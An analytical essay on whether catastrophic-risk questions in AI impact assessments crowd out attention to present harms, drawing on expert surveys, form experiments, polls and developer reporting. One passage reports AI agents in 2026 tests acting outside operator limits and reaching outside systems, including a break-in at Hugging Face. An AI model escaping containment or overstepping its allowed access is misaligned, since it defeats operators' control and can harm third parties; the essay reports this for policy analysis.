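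The choice of experts probably pushed the figures up. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry more than their colleagues. Different groups also rated different risks, with 100 of the 272 experts claiming expertise in discrimination and 84 in weapons and cyberattacks. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Forecasting tournaments that defined catastrophe far more strictly, as 800 million deaths, produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

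Even the lowest of those estimates implies 80,000 expected deaths, so the case for assessing the danger somewhere does not depend on the Delphi study's high figures. But the forecasts and the Delphi ratings both cover AI worldwide, so they don't show how risky the software in a particular benefits office is. The study also did not test whether any assessment form would find these risks.

### How far "speculative" still fits

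Domínguez Hernández and colleagues contrast documented harms with the speculative risks that governments discuss. That contrast became less clear in 2026 because AI models entered real outside systems during tests, as in the break-in at Hugging Face.

A catastrophe through loss of control would require a model to act outside the limits its operators set, reach systems it was not supposed to reach, and then cause harm on a huge scale before anyone could stop it. The first two steps have now happened. Only the third is still speculative, since none of these cases came close to a catastrophe. The cases also provide little evidence about how likely someone is to use AI to make a biological weapon, which is a different danger.

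A rights assessment would probably not have covered the Hugging Face break-in. Article 27 applies to deployers, not to a developer testing a model. Hugging Face was not a customer or a member of the public receiving a decision, so even a careful assessor listing affected groups could easily have left it out.

The incident also shows that some questions about loss of control now have factual answers. An assessor could ask whether a model can reach the internet from its test environment, who checks this, and who can stop the test. The OpenAI team that noticed the agent online in May could have answered the first question. It is less clear whether such questions belong in an impact assessment, because a security team could put them in its own checklist.

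### What an assessor could usefully answer

People outside the AI safety movement also doubt that assessments can anticipate harm. Christian Sandvig, who studies algorithms, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that some harms from algorithms are foreseeable and others are not, and that he feared there were many unforeseeable ones. In the testimony on openparliament.ca, he said that many scandals seemed to involve results nobody would have wanted. He said an assessment might have made the developers think more carefully, but he found it hard to imagine anyone foreseeing some of those results.

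Sandvig's doubt only partly helps the supporters' case. If he is right, existing forms miss many harms, including some much smaller than a catastrophe. But adding a question about catastrophe would not help assessors list disasters they cannot foresee.

Critics can also object that nobody could check the answers, since a reviewer has no more past cases to consult than the assessor does. The reviewer couldn't tell whether an assessor who answered "no" had investigated the question or just wanted to finish the form.

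This objection is strongest against questions that ask for a prediction. Reviewers can check whether a developer tested a model for help with weapons, what the tests found, and whether anyone has practised shutting the system down. Kolt suggests that governments could measure the abilities of the most advanced systems directly, or require developers to audit their systems and report the findings. Kolt would also protect and reward employees who disclose large dangers. These measures would give reviewers something to compare the form with, although people can only test for dangers that someone has thought of.

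Numerical probabilities are harder to defend. The Delphi experts still disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophic outcomes were after reading each other's reasons and having two chances to revise their answers. Saeri and colleagues explain that for risks such as dangerous capabilities and AI pursuing its own goals, there are no past frequencies on which to base an estimate. An official who fills in a form in an afternoon is unlikely to do better. A form that included catastrophic risk, as Barrett and colleagues have proposed, would be easier to defend if officials had to describe what a system can do and what would stop it, without estimating a probability.

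The remaining objection is that many assessors could do very little about a catastrophe. A department that uses a model to sort insurance claims did not train it and cannot remove information about chemistry from it. The Delphi experts gave the main responsibility for most risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments and other rule-makers. Saeri and colleagues conclude that, for some of the most severe risks, action by deployers would come too late or be too small.

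Kolt criticised the draft AI Act partly because it could shift responsibility from well-funded AI companies to the smaller organisations that adapt their models. Making every deployer answer questions about catastrophic risk in an impact assessment would repeat that mistake. The argument that harm-focused forms miss catastrophic risk is therefore much stronger for developers' assessments than for a form that every benefits office must complete.

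Some deployers can still do a lot to prepare for failures. The Delphi experts gave deployers moderate to high responsibility for many risks. A water company can keep trained staff and manual controls in case its software fails, and a hospital can do the same in case the model it shares with 199 others fails everywhere at once. Both already know enough to answer a question about backup plans, and an inspector could visit to check the answer. Yet the water company would not have to complete an Article 27 assessment, because critical infrastructure is exempt.

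## Experiments on assessment forms and on public concern

The closest thing to a direct test of how a form's questions affect assessors is Johnson and Heidari's *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023). In March 2023, 38 students in a university class held over Zoom filled in real forms for imaginary products. Most of the other experiments studied readers of assessments or members of the public, so their results apply less directly to assessors.

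### What a form makes people notice

The students were taking an elective on the ethics of AI and already knew some machine learning. They worked in teams of three or four, with each student playing a machine-learning scientist, a product manager or someone representing users. Each team got one of three forms: Canada's questionnaire, Microsoft's template, or a questionnaire from the US CIO Council, a group of federal technology officials.

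The product was a lifelike video chatbot. Half the teams assessed a version that users could set up for any conversation, and half assessed one that interviewed job applicants. During the 80-minute session, students answered a short questionnaire before the form and another after it. Both times, they picked the most urgent of seven values, such as fairness, privacy and safety, and listed the top three issues for the developers to address.

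Half the students picked a different value the second time, but every student filled in a form, so nobody knows how many would have changed their minds after an hour's discussion without one. Johnson and Heidari ran no significance tests and treat their numbers as suggestive.

The students' lists of issues are better evidence that the forms mattered. Five of the 14 students with Microsoft's template added stereotyping to their lists, and nobody with another form did. Several students with the American form, the only one with a question about under-18s, brought up the chatbot's effects on children.

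If five students had raised stereotyping at random, the chance that all five had Microsoft's template would be about 1 in 250. The evidence is weaker than this suggests, because the 14 students were in only four teams and teammates influence one another. Johnson and Heidari also found the pattern while reading the answers and had not predicted it.

Both sides can use this result. Supporters of catastrophic-risk questions can argue that assessors think about what the form mentions, so they can easily overlook catastrophe if the form never mentions it. Critics can reply that a new question takes attention away from other issues. A student who had already listed three issues had to drop one to add stereotyping.

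The lists are hard to interpret because they were limited to three issues. A student may have dropped an issue while remaining just as worried about it, and the list would still suggest dilution. But product teams often work from short lists of priorities, and engineers may spend no time on the fourth issue. Comparing the five students' lists from before and after would show which issues stereotyping replaced.

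No group had a catastrophic-risk question added to its form or removed. The seven values didn't include catastrophe, and "safety" meant reliability and protection from physical, emotional and psychological harm. A video chatbot is also a poor test case, since few people would expect one to cause mass casualties, whatever the form asked.

The ordinary forms already had, to a slight degree, the effect feared from catastrophic-risk questions, which is to make harm look like a job for engineers. With these forms, students' average rating of machine-learning experts' responsibility, relative to other people's, rose from 4.24 to 4.50 on a five-point scale. The rise was largest, at 0.42 points, among students with Canada's form, perhaps because it has the most detailed questions about mitigation. The students may become machine-learning experts themselves, so the rise could reflect a sense of duty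 more than a belief that lawyers and affected people matter less.

The students also wanted different things from the forms. One complained that Microsoft's template covered little beyond privacy and non-discrimination. Another said the Canadian form didn't ask which groups the model might harm most. Some objected to questions that did not apply to their product. Teams with the general-purpose chatbot found that parts of all three forms did not fit it. Kolt made the same complaint about rules written for systems with one intended use.

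Stories, like questions, can steer an assessor. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) reports an experiment in which some participants read a story about a healthcare system, others also discussed it interactively, and a control group had no story. In the control group, damage to health, loss of a service or benefit, and loss of privacy made up 79% of the answers. Participants who discussed a story spread their answers more widely, and only they mentioned cultural harms, political harms and violence that technology makes easier.

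The researchers measured this spread with Shannon entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of answers in category i. Entropy is higher when the answers are more evenly spread. It was 2.33 in the control group, 2.93 among those who only read a story and 3.70 among those who discussed one. Answers split equally among about 5, 8 and 13 categories (2^H), out of a possible 17, would have the same entropies.

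Listing a wider range of harms can look like dilution even when people pay as much attention to the old harms as before. If one group lists 10 privacy harms among 40 harms and another lists 10 among 60, privacy's share falls from 25% to 17%. Anyone testing a form with catastrophic-risk questions should therefore count and grade the answers about present harms, as well as calculate their share of the total.

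Prompting for a wider range of harms can also move work from the assessor to the reviewer. Buçinca, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *AHA!*, built a tool that generates examples of harm by asking online workers and a language model to complete short fictional scenes. It produced 4,113 examples for five uses of AI, an average of more than 800 each. Nine professionals who work on responsible AI reviewed the results and found harms they thought they would have missed. They also warned that the tool could replace the difficulty of thinking up harms with the demanding job of reviewing them. If a form with more questions has the same effect, the assessor's answers could improve while each one gets less scrutiny.

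### Form length and the quality of answers

How long a form takes depends heavily on who fills it in. In *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers* (2024), 15 researchers had a week to complete a template about the effects of their own work on society. They spent 81 minutes on average, but times ranged from 25 to 150 minutes. Eleven went back to the template at least once.

The number of questions therefore doesn't reliably predict how long an assessor will take, at least without a tight deadline. Given a new question, someone who spends 150 minutes on a template might take longer, while someone who spends 25 might write less. The times alone can't show whether assessors respond in these ways, or whether the slower researchers gave better answers.

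The closest experiment on length and quality tested people who read impact assessments. For *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) recruited 235 people in the United States: 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public. Each person read about two supermarket systems, one that recognised customers' faces at the checkout and one that read number plates in the car park. They read a full impact assessment report for one system and a short card for the other, and after each they wrote an email for or against the system.

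Two of the researchers scored the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used. A high score required a clear recommendation, details specific to the system, and arguments about matters such as its risks, data and safeguards.

| Readers | Email score, report | Email score, card | Arguments per email, report | Arguments per email, card | Time, report | Time, card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
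| Developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 2.61 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 2.95 | 3.26 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s |
| Members of the public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 1.57 | 2.34 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |

All three groups wrote better emails in less time with the card. This supports the critics' worry about reviewers, because people who had more to read made less use of it. However, the card also had plainer language, a clearer layout and colour-coded risk levels, so its length may not explain the improvement. A long form with a good summary might do as well. Some participants thought the card left out too much, and Bogucka and colleagues don't recommend it as a replacement for detailed reports.

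A card has a version of the top-three problem. Its phrases are about eight to eleven words long, and adding catastrophic risk would leave less room for everything else. If reviewers read only the card, somebody has to choose which risks appear on it, and a thorough answer about discrimination later in the report may make no difference.

Bogucka and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which people without technical expertise found a longer description of an AI model harder to understand than a short one, although they trusted the AI slightly less after reading the short one. They also mention a study of how completely developers fill in such descriptions on Hugging Face, which found that developers concentrated on training details and neglected environmental effects and evaluations. People filling in these documents may therefore skip social questions even when there are no catastrophic-risk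 questions to distract them.

Ordinary surveys offer weaker evidence. *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025) compared a 123-question telephone survey with a 46-question version, both run by an AI interviewer. People who finished rated the two versions similarly at the end of the call, but in a later survey far more people remembered the short one as a good experience. These ratings measure how people felt about the interview, and annoyed respondents can still answer accurately. The end-of-call ratings also leave out anyone who hung up, which probably biases them in favor of the long version.

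None of these researchers tested a shorter and a longer version of an AI impact assessment and graded the answers to the questions both versions shared. The argument about time in the earlier section on crowding out therefore rests mostly on arithmetic and the reasonable guess that tired people write worse answers.

### Whether warnings of catastrophe reduce other concerns

There is much more evidence about public opinion. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments, run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in total. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to select convenient results afterwards. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans.

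Participants saw five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, about its present harms, or about its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

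The effects below are differences in scale points between people who saw the existential headlines and the control group. The adjusted P value accounts for the large number of hypotheses tested, and researchers conventionally treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

| Rating | Study and scale | Effect | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
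| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | Study 2, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | Study 2, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

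The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. Six of the seven estimates for present harms also went up, though only one of the increases was statistically clear. People still worried more about present harms when they judged what AI could do and what was likely to happen.

The exception is in Study 2, where people who had read about extinction rated the likely impact of present harms 0.42 points lower. This fits the contrast effect described by Jecker and colleagues, in which bias looks trivial beside the end of humanity. The result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after adjustment, and it did not recur in the larger Study 3. The effect reported there, with its unadjusted P value of 0.45, implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4. A large fall is therefore unlikely, but the paper's title is more definite than its results for impact.

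The control group saw no headlines at all, so comparing it with people who saw the existential headlines doesn't test many critics' fear that stories about extinction will replace stories about discrimination. Testing that would require comparing people who read about extinction with people who spent the same time reading about present harms, and asking what each group lost by missing the other stories.

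A bigger difficulty in applying the results to assessments is that a survey participant can give every harm 10 out of 10, but an assessor with an hour left has to divide it among the questions. Suppose an assessor rates discrimination at 8 out of 10 for seriousness and spends 60 minutes on it. If a question about catastrophe is then added to the form and takes up 20 of those minutes, discrimination gets a third less time, even though the assessor would still rate it at 8.

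Rankings come closer to the assessor's position, because one item can move up only if another moves down. Hoes and Gilardi included rankings in their first two studies, but the article tests the distraction claim with ratings. Hoes is also more cautious than the article's title in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, claiming only that talk of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, also cites the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

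### What people choose when they have to choose

Voters can worry about AI without making it a political priority. In a 2026 poll of 3,008 registered American voters (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*), 27% said AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two. If the poll had asked only about extinction, AI would have looked like one of the country's most pressing political issues.

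Experts' answers also depend on the question format. In the Delphi study, overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked eighth when experts named their top three concerns, but twentieth by average severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may have picked risks outside their own field that stood out to them, or cared about something the severity scale left out. The two rankings differed in more than format, because only experts who knew about a risk rated its severity.

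*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages with 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out which would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a politician. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants had to pick the most and the least compelling of four messages.

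Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk came last. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. The result was inconvenient for the researchers, who want the public to press for policies against extinction as well as nearer harms. It suggests that campaigners who bring up human extinction will struggle to draw the public away from worries about work and family.

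The evidence is less reassuring about discrimination, which is central to most impact assessments. The nearest theme tested was inequality, and people often picked its messages as the least compelling too. An assessor who shared the public's priorities might therefore neglect both discrimination and extinction in favour of jobs. The method gives only relative scores, so a message can come last among 18 even if everyone finds it moderately persuasive. The order could also change with different wording. One mental health message, about AI as a therapist, did badly enough to pull down the average for its theme.

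Messages about catastrophic risk may become more persuasive than they have been. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups from July and August 2026 in which liberal and conservative men and women reacted to messages on AI risk as they heard them. In the first round, the message cited warnings from Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In the second round, the polling firm replaced the warnings with an account of the Hugging Face break-in, and participants found catastrophic risk much more plausible.

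Focus groups are small, and Engagious changed other parts of the script between rounds, so this evidence is weaker than a randomized experiment's. It still makes the earlier findings look dated, because Hoes and Gilardi's participants read about extinction in 2024, when they had no comparable incident to connect it with. A catastrophe that people find more believable might draw more attention away from present harms. But the Engagious script covered jobs, privacy and harm to children before catastrophe, and participants supported the proposed rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe. One message can evidently cover both present and future dangers without weakening the case for acting on the present ones.

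### Whether worry and attention run out

Many arguments about distraction rest on the "finite pool of worry", an idea the psychologist Elke Weber developed in the 1990s to explain changes in concern about the environment. The idea is that people have a limited capacity to worry, so a new fear pushes out an old one. Research after the 2008 recession seemed to support it, because concern about climate change fell as economic worries grew.

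The Covid-19 pandemic was a harder test, since it gave almost everyone a serious new worry at once. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. Three of four measures of how serious people thought climate change was did not change significantly. The fourth, about the danger to "you and your family", fell by 0.10 points on a five-point scale. In the second survey, during a long lockdown, 55% called climate change the bigger threat to the world's future, and 33% chose Covid.

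People did talk about climate change less, though. The share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% between March and August 2020. Evensen and colleagues had no comparison group without a pandemic, and climate protests and wildfires during the same period may have kept concern from falling. Climate change was also a familiar worry by then, and concern about a less familiar problem might have fallen more easily.

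In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino, Weber and colleagues (2023) also found that people in the United States, Italy and China paid less attention to climate change as Covid took up more of their attention, but did not worry about it less. They concluded that attention may be finite but that there is limited evidence of a finite pool of worry. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people, calls the evidence mixed and cites studies in which climate worry did fall during the pandemic or during armed conflicts.

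For impact assessments, attention matters more than worry. An assessor can remain worried about discrimination while spending their time on something else, and worry alone doesn't help people who suffer discrimination. The pandemic studies therefore support the critics more than their headline results suggest. They are only an analogy, though. A pandemic that closes schools takes far more attention than ten questions on a form, and a form keeps the old questions in front of the assessor.

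*A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020), an early version of the study, drew on about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles from six cities. When Covid got more attention, climate change and terrorism got less, but the economy and unemployment got more. The pandemic was putting people out of work, so thinking about it led people to think about unemployment too.

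Questions might connect AI's present harms and catastrophic risks in the same way, but probably only if they apply to both, as the question of who can shut a system down does. A question about nerve agents, for example, is unlikely to remind anyone of wrongful benefit decisions.

CU Boulder's *Waning attention to climate change amid pandemic could have lasting effects* (2020) describes an experiment by the psychologists Jennifer Cole, Kellen Mrkva and Leaf Van Boven with 100 students and 100 other adults. Pictures of 12 environmental hazards flashed on a screen in random order, and the researchers drew participants' attention to some of them, for example by having people press a key whenever they saw a wildfire. After only a few seconds of this attention, participants rated those hazards as more frightening and more serious than the others. In one version, they also chose a hazard to write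 to Congress about, and tended to choose one they had been watching for.

This is probably the best psychological evidence that a form's questions could change how assessors rank harms, and it fits the classroom result on stereotyping. But the comparison was between the watched hazards and the others, so concern about the watched ones could have risen without concern about the others falling. Pressing a key for a wildfire is also very different from writing a considered answer about one. If brief attention is enough to raise concern, a form that asks about both discrimination and catastrophe should raise concern about both.

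### When minor information weakens serious information

In psychology, the "dilution effect" has a narrower meaning than dilution in the dispute over assessments. Richard Nisbett, Henry Zukier and Ronald Lemley named it in 1981 after finding that people made less extreme predictions about someone when they read irrelevant details alongside revealing ones. One explanation is that people average all the details instead of ignoring the irrelevant ones. For example, a reader who rates a serious fact at 8 out of 10 and an unimportant one at 2 might rate the two together at 5.

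Philip Tetlock and Richard Boettger reported in 1989 that the dilution effect was stronger in people who expected to have to justify their judgements, as most assessors and reviewers do. In 1996 Tetlock and other colleagues found that the effect disappeared among such people once they knew that some of the information might be irrelevant. Part of the effect seems to arise because people assume that nobody would give them a fact without a reason. In 2017 Niro Sivanathan and Hemant Kakkar found a similar effect in drug advertisements, where people thought a drug's side effects were less severe overall when minor ones were listed along with the serious ones.

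An assessment form at a benefits office could produce the same reaction. A reviewer who reads that a system wrongly rejects disabled applicants, and then reads ten assurances that it cannot build weapons or escape human control, may conclude that the system is fairly safe overall. The finding would be diluted in the reviewer's mind, much as it is in a percentage score when a form gains questions whose answer is nearly always "no". If Tetlock's result carries over, telling the reviewer in a note that those ten questions do not apply to the system would help.

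Questions about present harms could also dilute attention to catastrophic risks. If a model can help design a pathogen, the serious answer is the one about weapons, and the reviewer may reach it after several pages of mild answers about privacy, accessibility and the tone of the model's replies.

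## Records of attention, funding and company reporting

In survey experiments like Hoes and Gilardi's, researchers showed participants headlines about extinction. If such warnings weaken people's concern about present harms outside of experiments too, the effect should eventually appear in search data, grants, laws and company reports.

An analysis posted online in late 2023 used records of this kind to check whether attention to existential risk had taken attention or money away from AI's present harms. It found some reason to think that this had not yet happened. Its author worked in AI governance and was closer to the safety advocates than to their critics.

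Trends in these records can hide dilution or suggest it where there is none. Suppose newspapers publish 100 articles about algorithmic bias one year and 120 the next, while articles about extinction rise from 10 to 200. Coverage of bias has grown, but without the extinction stories it might have reached 150 articles, in which case it lost 30. Or suppose articles about bias fall to 80 because a new government has dropped the subject. The extinction stories would then seem to have displaced them, despite having nothing to do with the fall. Measuring dilution requires an estimate of what would have happened without the extinction warnings, which a trend alone does not provide.

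### Searches, grants and laws in 2023

Public interest in existential risk grew quickly after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Over the following months, Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" also rose. Searches for prominent critics, including Timnit Gebru and Joy Buolamwini, and for organisations such as the AI Now Institute stayed about level or rose.

The release of GPT-4 could explain all of this, because a striking new product makes people curious about everything to do with AI. The author tried to remove that effect by controlling for general interest in AI in a statistical model of searches since January 2022. For most topics, the remaining effect of interest in extinction was indistinguishable from zero. There were two exceptions. When searches about extinction rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much a series normally varies, searches for copyright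 fell by 0.3 standard deviations (95% interval 0.1 to 0.4), and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, rose by 0.3 (0.1 to 0.5).

The model works only if nothing else affects both kinds of search. A televised hearing that covered both extinction and copyright would violate this assumption. The author accepted that the assumption was false and called the results weak evidence.

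Searches can also jump for no clear reason. Search interest in "AI risk" and "AI safety" rose sharply on 5 June 2025, stayed high until 1 August and dropped back the next day, according to a forum post, *Why did interest in AI risk and AI safety spike in June*. One suggested cause was an EU consultation on high-risk AI, but it opened a day after the jump, and its length did not quite match that of the spike. The rise in searches from May to June may therefore not reflect a rise in public concern.

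The 2023 analysis also counted Twitter followers. Critics who focus on present harms gained followers at least as fast during the extinction headlines as before, and at least three, including the linguist Emily Bender, saw sudden jumps. But people may have followed Bender to watch the argument about extinction, so the counts are weak evidence of attention to wrongful benefit decisions.

Funding is closer to what critics worry about. The Ford and MacArthur foundations, two major funders of work on AI ethics, made large grants in 2023 to groups including the Algorithmic Justice League and Gebru's research institute. In November of that year, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, without giving a timetable. Foundations can take many months to decide on a grant, so they may have committed some of this money before the warnings. The grants make a sudden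 collapse in funding unlikely, but they could not show a slow decline.

The record on policy was mixed. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Buolamwini, who had warned that talk of hypothetical dangers diverts lawmakers, called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress introduced bills on workers' rights, privacy and deepfakes. But at the UK's AI Safety Summit the following month, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and only one covered democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said existing international processes and national governments were better placed to handle present harms.

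AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* reports that American government documents from 2016 and European Commission documents from 2021 did not list the collapse of society among AI's risks, but that by September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating a warning about extinction. This is good evidence that officials had added a risk to their list, but weaker evidence that they had dropped any, since the EU went on to adopt the AI Act in 2024 with a duty to assess effects on fundamental rights. Nobody knows whether that duty would have been stronger if von der Leyen had not mentioned extinction.

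The author also looked for a parallel in environmental policy. Air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide, yet climate change, whose worst effects lie ahead, gets more attention at international meetings. That could be seen as a distraction, although rich countries mostly took up climate change after they had begun to control air pollution, and the share of their deaths linked to air pollution has fallen since. As with AI, the record does not show how much faster that share would have fallen without the attention to the future risk.

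All these figures date from a period when the warnings may not have influenced the public much. Trippenbach and colleagues found little strong evidence that the extinction warnings of 2023 and after had increased public interest in regulating AI. A warning that barely changes what people care about can do little to distract them from present harms, so these figures are a poor guide to what a more successful warning would do.

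### The surge of September 2026

That more successful warning came in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the audiences for three resignation posts. Jan Leike's, on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, had 6.1 million views; Mrinank Sharma's, on leaving Anthropic in February 2026, had about a million in its first two days; and Coxon's had more than 100 million within days. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) describes millions of people discovering that AI researchers routinely estimate the probability of human extinction.

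The surge would be a better test of dilution than 2023 if nothing else had changed, but Americans were already turning against data centres. Polls in February and March 2026 found majority opposition for the first time, and local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter. By September, 77% of respondents in one survey were worried about higher electricity prices. Lichtenberg suggests that this backlash gave Coxon a receptive audience that earlier whistleblowers had lacked. If so, concern about a present harm helped to spread concern about a future one, whereas critics argue that concern about future harms draws attention away from present ones.

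Lichtenberg also mentions the "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a belief that grows more convincing because people keep hearing it. A true warning can spread this way as easily as a false one, so the number of views does not measure how good Coxon's argument was or how many people changed their minds.

According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of American liberals concerned that AI could end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. In a separate series of small surveys, a group concerned with extinction risk asked Americans to list three events that could wipe out humanity. The share who named AI was 7% in December 2022, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in the latest survey, later in 2026. AI must have displaced other items on some of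 these lists, but those items were other causes of extinction, such as nuclear war, rather than present harms such as discrimination.

These figures show how far worry about extinction has spread but don't show whether other worries changed. The difference between liberals and conservatives suggests a test. If worry about extinction displaces worry about biased software, liberals' concern about bias should have fallen relative to conservatives' since 2023. Party politics would complicate the result, because the two groups disagree about discrimination for reasons unrelated to AI. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a similar divide over AI's risks in general, which 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered very serious.

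It is also too early to look for effects on grants or on the time that organisations give to their assessments.

### How developers report on bias

Company reports are closer to impact assessments than tweets or polls are, because someone at the company has to decide which harms to test for and describe. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined the reports accompanying 186 releases of general-purpose models, along with 248 later sources, most of them by outside researchers. They scored each report on seven subjects, giving 0 for no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with little explanation, and 3 for enough detail to understand the results. They adjusted these criteria when scoring environmental and financial costs.

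Two thirds of the release reports had no evaluation of bias at all. Half had none of sensitive content, such as hate speech, and 92% had nothing on the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content. Reuel and colleagues published the average scores by quarter. Weighting each quarter by its number of models gives these yearly averages:

| Year | Models | Bias | Sensitive content | Privacy | Environmental costs |
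|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 0.94 | 1.12 | 0.18 | 1.71 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| 2025 (to September) | 47 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

The score for bias fell by about two fifths between 2022 and 2025, while extinction became a mainstream subject. Of the trends in company records, this one best fits the critics' fears.

Part of the fall may reflect a change in which developers were releasing models. American developers averaged 1.09 for bias and Chinese developers 0.25, so a growing share of Chinese models would lower the average even if no company changed how it reported. But Reuel and colleagues also found declines within companies. Meta reported in detail on bias in its early models, up to Llama 2, but only vaguely in its most recent one, and Google and Anthropic showed similar trends. The average for bias did rise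 to 1.09 in the third quarter of 2025, its highest in more than two years, but that quarter had only 11 models, so two or three careful reports could have produced the rise.

The other columns fit the displacement explanation less well. Scores for sensitive content fell by a little over a quarter, somewhat less than those for bias, and privacy scores started so low that they could not fall much. Environmental reporting fell by more than four fifths. If attention to catastrophic risk were displacing attention to present harms in general, it is not obvious why reporting on carbon emissions would have fallen so much more than reporting on hate speech.

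Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models, and their answers suggest other explanations. One said bias was "not a priority right now" and, in the current political climate, was "something we downplay". The same person said evaluations often go ahead only if they help to sell the product, affect business results or satisfy a regulator. Another said companies avoided reporting on the environment because they did not want to look bad. A third pointed to a lack of good tests for bias, and said toxic output got more attention because companies saw it as a threat to their reputations.

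None of the explanations quoted in the paper's results involves catastrophic risk. Ten interviews are too few to rule it out as a cause, and people may not know why their company's priorities shifted. The answers do support one of the critics' claims, that companies say least about harms that could embarrass them. But companies seem able to say little about these harms without turning to catastrophic risk as a more comfortable subject.

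Outside researchers wrote much more detailed evaluations, with an average score of 2.64 against 0.77 for developers. The comparison favors outside researchers, because a developer that tests nothing scores zero, while an outsider who tests nothing publishes no study and is left out of the average. Still, developers could have said more about bias, since others tested the same models.

### Bias and catastrophe in the same documents

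Reuel and colleagues did not score reporting on catastrophic risk. They excluded joint evaluations with outside bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute because those dealt with subjects like biological weapons. Readers therefore cannot use the study to check whether reporting on catastrophic risk rose as scores for bias fell.

A system card, the report that a developer publishes about a new model and its tests, often covers both catastrophic risks and present harms. Seven outside experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence gathered up to June 2026, including system cards. They gave Anthropic a C+ for risk assessment, which mostly concerns dangerous capabilities, and one reviewer praised the company's tests of whether models can deceive people or do AI research on their own. As a rough comparison, Anthropic averaged 1.22 out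 of 3 for bias and 0.11 for privacy in Reuel and colleagues' data.

Critics would expect this contrast from a company preoccupied with catastrophe. But Google DeepMind also got a C+ for risk assessment, and Google had the highest scores of any large developer for both bias (2.0) and privacy (1.27). A company can evidently do detailed work on dangerous capabilities and still report on present harms. The bias and privacy scores come from reports up to 2025 and the grades from 2026, so neither comparison shows how any one card divides its space between catastrophic risks and present harms.

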